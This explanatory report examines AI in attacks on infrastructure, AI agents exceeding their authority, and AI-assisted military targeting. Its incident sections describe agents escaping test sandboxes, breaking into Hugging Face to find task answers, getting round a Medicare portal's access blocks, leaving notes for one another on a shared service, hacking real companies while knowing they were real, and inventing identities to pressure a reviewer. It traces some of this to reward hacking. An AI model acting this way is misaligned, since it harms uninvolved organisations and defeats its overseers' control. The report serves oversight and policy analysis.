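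Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker and test a report's claims. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused those behind such studies of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic also corrected its account, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

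The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret even if it is accurate, because the share of work done is little guide to who did the difficult parts. But none of the criticism shows that the campaign did not happen, and the Monterrey case gives the broader claim some support. Anthropic observed GTG-1002 through its customers' use of Claude. Gambit and Dragos worked from an intruder's recovered files, and they also found a person directing a commercial model that did much of the technical work.

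### What threat reports leave out

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic holds the records of how its customers used Claude and the agencies have not published the evidence behind their advisory. By contrast, the task force on the 2003 blackout published a minute-by-minute account that engineers at other utilities could compare with their own records.

Many of the people supplying the evidence work for companies that sell security products. The Siemens advisory names Claroty, Dragos and Nozomi Networks as examples of companies whose products can monitor OT. Dragos wrote the Monterrey account. A Nozomi executive told Sabin, with "medium confidence", that the same attackers were behind the US water attacks and a reported four-day shutdown at a British power plant. Ynet described a Claroty experiment in which AI took 28 minutes to reproduce about six months of research on industrial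 refrigeration.

A company's commercial interests can influence the advice that comes with a finding, even when the finding is correct. Dragos, which sells network monitoring, warns utilities that prevention alone will become less effective and that they need to monitor their networks. An executive at OPSWAT, which sells tools for screening files and portable devices, recommends "a prevention-first strategy" in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026). But Dragos has little to gain from playing down a threat, so its judgement that AI added no new industrial capability deserves some extra weight.

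There is no count of how often attackers use AI against infrastructure, and this is the most serious gap for anyone estimating the risk. The Monterrey intrusion came to light because Gambit recovered the intruder's files, and a more careful intruder might have left none. An AI company can monitor its own service for misuse, but not a downloaded model running on someone's private computer. Failed attempts, such as those where an AI-written script does not work, are also seldom reported. The known cases could therefore make AI look either more or less useful to attackers than it is.

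The success rate of AI-assisted attacks cannbe calculated without knowing how many were attempted. For example, using invented figures, if five attacks on utilities succeed in a year, the success rate is one in two if attackers made ten attempts, but one in 2,000 if they made 10,000. Even the correct rate would not show what AI contributed. If half of all attackers use AI for routine coding, AI will turn up in about half of all successful attacks even if it makes no difference to the outcome. In laboratory tests, the number of attempts is known. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes simulations in which leading models produced workable attack plans about 90% of the time.

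Surveys of operators provide some evidence. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 58% of respondents reported malware that adapts itself to evade OT detection, according to Help Net Security. One in five reported deepfakes aimed at plant staff, who often approve changes by telephone because they recognise the caller's voice. But only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, so respondents may have missed some of these attacks and suspected AI where there was none. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, found that attackers got in by largely the same routes as the year before, but faster, on a larger scale and with less chance of detection. Dragos and the experts Sabin interviewed reached similar conclusions, though they and Hoffman all work in the same industry and probably read one another's reports.

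### AI in defence

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic reported that its own investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 case, which is evidence of about the same quality as the rest of that report. For OT, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites experts who believe AI gives security teams capabilities they have never had before. Their opinion is much weaker evidence than the Monterrey files. An attack that AI prevents may leave little to write about, but security companies have a strong incentive to publicise a success.

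Most of the protections that worked in the cases above were ordinary. At Monterrey, the intruder could not guess a password, and in July, utilities that could switch to manual operation were better able to limit the damage. The EPA has told water systems that they can often improve security by changing procedures rather than buying expensive equipment. However, it withdrew an earlier attempt to require basic measures after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

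Using AI in a plant may also give attackers another route to its controls. Help Net Security reports that 37% of organisations in the SANS survey had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Of the deployments already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, and respondents did not know whether another 26% could. Hoffman recommends that plants reject any AI-generated target value outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast values can change, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety.

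## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

In the attacks described so far, people used AI to help them break into systems. In 2026, AI companies and governments also reported cases in which nobody had asked for the break-in. Staff gave an AI agent a legitimate task, and the agent entered or tampered with somebody else's computers to complete it. An AI company can deal with misuse by refusing to serve criminals, but that does not help when the person giving the instructions is honest.

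ABC News reported in August that an AI assistant in ordinary use had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. A day after the news report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, linked the case to its warnings about agents that take shortcuts (ASD, 2026). The more serious cases all happened while AI companies or a government institute were training or testing models.

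### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to an OpenAI technical report, the agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

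The agents looked for the answers to the tasks instead of solving them. From 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet. They inferred that the solutions might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with login details that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the units that serve its datasets, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

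Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an alert pointed OpenAI staff to unusual activity inside the company. On 20 July they connected this activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face, a week after the intrusion had ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

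Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the shared software service, which became an unofficial message board. An internal team saw some of this, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the run did not need to stop. When the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents got out through a different flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. FirstEnergy's computer staff made a similar mistake in 2003, when they restarted a machine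 without checking whether the alarms worked.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine when it visited a portal for aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent's access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around the blocks. It obtained non-public statistics and internal file names. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

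OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing past agent activity after the Hugging Face incident. It notified the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That was about twelve weeks after the access. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company knew about it for at least four weeks before notifying the government.

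The government added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email was sent. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that his colleagues had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical staff.

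### Intrusions during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

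In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's login details to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

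The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and sent notices to the organisations on 27 July, so most of the delay came before 24 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third.

### Who can detect an overstepping agent

Hugging Face was the only victim in these cases known to have detected the intrusion itself. The other organisations learned of theirs because a developer reviewed its own records, and both developers did so only after Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. A water utility could also have to rely on a developer to discover an intrusion if an outside agent entered its office network and left no obvious damage.

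Kwon told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests. He said that, the previous week, this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI also said it would support compulsory disclosure, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was already preparing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Fortune also noted that monitoring faces a difficulty, because the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests. Investigators rely heavily on that reasoning to reconstruct what an agent did and why.

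### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident while measuring how well agents could attack a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer reviewer into approving it, but the reviewer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down the tests within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

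Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. This figure doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, allowed open internet access and set the agents a hacking task without specifically telling them to leave outsiders alone. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

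The percentage also depends on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, about 3% of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined. Anthropic's review found a much lower rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts.

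Nobody has published the two counts needed to calculate how often agents overstep in ordinary use: the tasks that customers give to agents with the normal safeguards on, and the tasks in which an agent oversteps. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If that is right, 8.2% is probably far too high for most customers. It may be closer to the true rate for an organisation that gives an agent wide access and a task that the agent cannot complete by permitted means.

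### Faulty tests or faulty models

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. Its models had been given false information about their surroundings, and realistic targets are normal in such exercises. OpenAI has reported that its models also reached the internet through a misconfiguration in tests run by Irregular, so two competing developers were exposed to mistakes at the same supplier.

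Some of the tasks were faulty as well. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, there were 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and some of these may be impossible. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. AISI also found that errors in its instructions had led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not succeed without going beyond the task.

Faulty tests do not explain all of these incidents. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned that it was in a simulation again after all. The Medicare case is the hardest to blame on the set-up of a hacking exercise, because the agent's task was to look up health spending.

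OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions of the company's models as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI traced the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

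Outside investigators reached a compatible conclusion about the agents' aims. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days of work at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

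The most likely explanation is that faulty tests gave the agents the opportunity and that training had made them more inclined to take it. How much each contributed is still unclear. The Decoder reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has said a thorough investigation would require outsiders to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and examine the training data.

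Newer models may behave better, but the evidence is limited. Of Anthropic's three models, only the most recent stopped, and the company cautioned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### Whether any agent reached physical controls or weapons

None of these accounts describes an agent reaching OT or a weapon system. The Medicare portal was a standalone statistics service, and Hugging Face hosts software and data. Anthropic did not name the three organisations its models entered, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them runs infrastructure. KBC mentioned no physical effects from the New South Wales hack, the latest of these incidents. In October OpenAI was still reviewing tests going back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge.

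Unauthorised access by an AI agent is an uncertain risk, because people have observed how it can happen but nobody can estimate how often it does. Physical damage by an agent that was only trying to finish an ordinary task is still speculative. The closest evidence comes from Monterrey, where Claude picked out a route towards the water utility's controls without being asked to look for one. However, it was working for an intruder, and it failed to get in.

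Infrastructure operators can act before the dispute over causes is settled. They cannot retrain a supplier's model, but they can decide which systems an agent can reach and whether it can change settings or only recommend changes. Keeping an agent disconnected from a system is a stronger protection than instructing it to stay within bounds, although the Hugging Face agents showed that a shared service can provide a connection its owners did not know about.

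## What is known of AI in military and intelligence use

Armed forces have deliberately used AI to help choose what to attack. No developer has reported that one of its agents gained access to a weapon by overstepping a task. Most of the public evidence on AI in targeting comes from two wars, Israel's in Gaza and the US war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and much of it comes from anonymous sources.

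### Four uses and the decision left to a person

Target identification means finding people, vehicles or buildings that a force might attack. The US military does this partly with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask Maven for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. An officer then decides whether to strike.

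Ukrainian companies build drones that can partly steer themselves to a target. One manufacturer, Ihor Matviyuk, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final strike to a person.

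In planning and command support, software proposes how to carry out an attack. Maven suggests the best-placed unit, the route and the munitions for hitting a target, and a commander chooses. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems but could now go from finding a target to acting on it in a single system. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that US commanders distinguish between AI that supports this sequence of decisions and AI that controls it.

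The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 for intelligence analysis. The system was meant to sort through drone footage for possible militant hideouts, leaving analysts to judge what the footage showed. According to Klare, it can now also review damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. The four uses therefore overlap, and a mistake in the analysis can pass into the target list and then the attack plan without anyone rechecking the original evidence.

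### Israel's reported systems in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. He told Democracy Now! that it had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians. An extract in Longreads (2024) says that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One unnamed source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm the person was male. At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system made errors, according to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*.

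The Conversation describes two other systems covered in his reporting. Habsora, or "the Gospel", picks out buildings and facilities that militants might be using. "Where's Daddy?" alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to their family.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this. In its reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

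Both sides accept that the database exists and that analysts use it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. Both could be accurate about how carefully people checked, because the IDF described its rules and Abraham's source described what officers did.

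Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the Israeli army's digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

American officials have confirmed more. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sift data and that people would always make the final decision to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He named no systems, but Stanley described Maven in public the next day. Military Times reports that Maven contained Anthropic's Claude, which ranked targets and drafted legal justifications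 for strikes. Anthropic had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon has since barred the company and has had to recruit other suppliers.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Nobody has said how many of these targets were found by AI and how many were already on lists that people had compiled.

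On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while KEYT, an American broadcaster, cited Iranian state media's higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but several news organisations have quoted unnamed officials as saying that American forces carried out the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

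NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest account of what went wrong, a Bloomberg investigation based on information from more than two dozen anonymous current and former US officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted walls. Some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military, so the site went into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

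Some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data that went into Maven or for spotting flaws in that data, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. The company has reportedly since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

The officials blamed other factors as well as AI. They said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to settle targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the main database dates from the 1980s and still depends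 heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

Other sources say that AI was not to blame. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) spoke to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. They also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. According to Klare, officials had told The New York Times much the same.

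Those accounts date from March, and investigators did not submit their findings to Central Command until April. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because it is later and includes people involved in the inquiry, but anonymous officials may prefer to blame a contractor's software or their political superiors rather than their own colleagues. In both versions, people caused the original error by failing to update a record. It is still disputed whether staff would have caught the error if they had not been counting on Maven to do so. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that none of the available reporting establishes that AI independently decided to attack a school.

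### How errors get past the people who check

Software that works from an outdated record will reach the wrong answer faster than a person would. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He argues that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies current military tasks.

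Summaries can also create false confidence. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture. An officer who had to consult eight or nine separate systems might have noticed that two of them disagreed. On a single map, a site that analysts last examined seven years ago can look as certain as one they examined that morning, unless the designers show how old the evidence is. At Minab, even a perfect summary of the main database would have been wrong, because the 2019 observations were stored elsewhere.

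Reviewers also need enough time. Without it, they are in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003, who had a label on a screen and no good way to question it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long anyone spent on each, because many people can review targets at once and, according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would have looked over preselected targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A committee would need to know how many minutes of human attention each target received, and the Pentagon has not published that figure.

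### Why an accuracy rate can mislead

The software sometimes misidentifies objects. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The figures predate the war, and Palantir may have improved the system since. They are also hard to use without knowing what total the percentages were calculated from.

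Two different rates describe how well a system tells targets from everything else. Sensitivity is the share of true targets that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-targets that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that a system with 90% for both examines 10,000 buildings, of which 100, or 1%, are military. It flags 90 of the 100 military buildings. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 civilian ones, which is 990. Of the 1,080 buildings on its list, only 90 are military, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of true targets:

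share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The same system gives very different results depending on where a force uses it:

| Military buildings among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

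A contractor could truthfully report that 90% of its product's flags were correct in a test where half the images showed military sites. If a force then used the product to search a whole city, more than nine in ten flags might be wrong.

Human review can remove many of the incorrect flags, but only if it is independent. If a reviewer is also right 90% of the time and works from different evidence, the reviewer keeps 81 of the 90 correct flags and 99 of the 990 incorrect ones. The share that is correct rises from 8% to 45%, a large improvement but still far too low to justify a strike without further checks. If the reviewer approves whatever the software suggests, the share stays at 8%. A reviewer who consults the same outdated database as the software may do little better, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

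### What secrecy removes

A committee would need to know how many targets the software proposed, how many were rejected by human reviewers, and how many of the rest turned out to be wrong to calculate an error rate for AI-assisted targeting. It would need comparable counts for targeting without AI to judge whether AI helps. The US government has published the number of targets it struck, but that number combines targets from every source and leaves out those that reviewers rejected.

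The record of errors is just as incomplete. Outsiders learned about the Minab strike because the victims were children, there were many of them, and journalists could buy satellite images of the site. A mistaken strike on a remote house may never become public. The known errors are therefore an unknown fraction of all errors, and there is no reliable denominator for calculating an error rate.

Even the Minab findings were still unpublished in late November, according to O'Connor. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that the report would not appear before the elections. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress aim to force its release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the House armed services committee the report within 30 days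 of completion, but that deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is continuing.

Routine evidence has also become scarcer. The Pentagon's independent office for testing new weapons removed all its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to publish the annual ones (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon has defended cuts to the office as a way to save money. Two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, replied that publishing the reports helps ensure the military fixes dangerous faults.

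Armed forces have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew when Maven fails could try to create those conditions. That is a much stronger argument for keeping the figures from the public than from legislators cleared to see secrets. Some of the figures may not exist even in classified form. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries cannot say whether their AI tools are making things better or worse unless they assess the effects of operations that involve them. A command with one specialist in civilian harm is unlikely to assess many of these operations.

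For now, the risk of harm from AI-assisted targeting is uncertain. The Minab accounts describe a plausible mechanism in some detail, but nobody outside government can estimate how often it causes harm.

### The military case for AI

The best-supported argument for these systems is speed. Cooper said that they can turn work that used to take hours or even days into seconds, which matters when a missile launcher may soon move. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* ("Anthropic's artificial intelligence directed the strikes on more than 6,000 targets") cites The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal for the claim that about 20 people did in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. This claim is second-hand but consistent with the officials' statements.

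The benefit of speed to the United States is less clear. Ten days into the war, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iran's drone attacks had fallen by 83% and its ballistic missile attacks by 90%. Faster targeting may have contributed, but so did the very large number of bombs and missiles used, and nobody has separated their effects. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Feldstein believes that leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory.

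The case that AI makes targeting more precise is promising but has less evidence behind it. Software could compare every target with recent satellite images and public maps, a check that people have time to make for only some of them. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for this, and such a check might have caught the error at Minab. In practice, RUSI judged that Israel had used its tools more for speed than for accuracy, and neither government has published error rates with and without AI.

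Commanders can use the time AI saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Legislators who approve defence budgets could make those features a condition of purchase.

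## Laboratory tests of AI attacks on industrial systems

Laboratory tests can show how many attacks were attempted, which reports of real attacks do not. In 2026, three groups published results relevant to industrial systems. Frenos, an OT security company, asked models to plan attacks. The UK's AISI had models attack simulated networks, and Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defence and technology contractor, had them attack real industrial equipment.

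### Plans for attacks

Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models. Of these, 13,884 required a single decision, 576 were simulated runs, and 2,520 required a complete plan for an attack on an industrial system. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts at a plan, and Yeni Safak gives the range for those three as 89.5% to 92.9%. Three other models that Frenos also placed at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American model in 5.2%.

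If Frenos divided the attempts about equally, each model made about 250, enough to estimate a rate of 90% to within about four percentage points. Chance therefore does not explain the gap between the models. Safety training might explain part of it, because a low score can mean either that a model could not write the plan or that it refused to. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check which ones tend to refuse such requests. If refusals account for much of the gap, an attacker who found a way around them might do far better than the low scores suggest.

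Frenos gave the models information about their targets and asked them to plan the steps towards a set objective. A real attacker would first have to gather that information, then carry out the plan on equipment that might not match it. Some of the plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the model did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. However, its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the software guiding the models was relatively simple and that better software could have raised their scores. The 90% rate may therefore understate how well the best models can plan, but it is not an estimate of how often an attack would work.

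### Simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an attack itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

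Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

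The second range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to a water plant or power station. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of this range, so AISI learned little about how the model would handle OT. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

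Both ranges are easier targets than a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The scores also depend on how much computing AISI allows. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress, with no level at which the gains stopped. AISI's limit was 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and a patient attacker could use more.

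AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger protections and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research part of the network in every run they completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI kept internet access switched off, a sensible precaution given that agents in its earlier range tests had acted against real organisations.

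These are the strongest results of their kind, but AISI attached many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The simulated computers ran automated protection, but no security team was watching, and one standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The range has no cloud services, real users or old equipment, all of which most companies have. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but the lack of forgotten old machines probably made the network harder to attack than many real ones.

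Zero Energy is an office network. It matters to infrastructure because intruders often try to reach a plant through its office network, as the Monterrey intruder did. A model that can take over the office network would still have to get into the OT and understand the equipment there.

### What three successes in ten attempts can support

Three of the ten attempts at Cooling Tower succeeded, a rate of 30%, but the rate could be quite different if AISI repeated the test indefinitely. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 7% to 65%.

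The interval excludes true success rates that are hard to reconcile with the result. If the true rate were 6.7%, only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts would produce three or more successes. If it were 65.2%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%.

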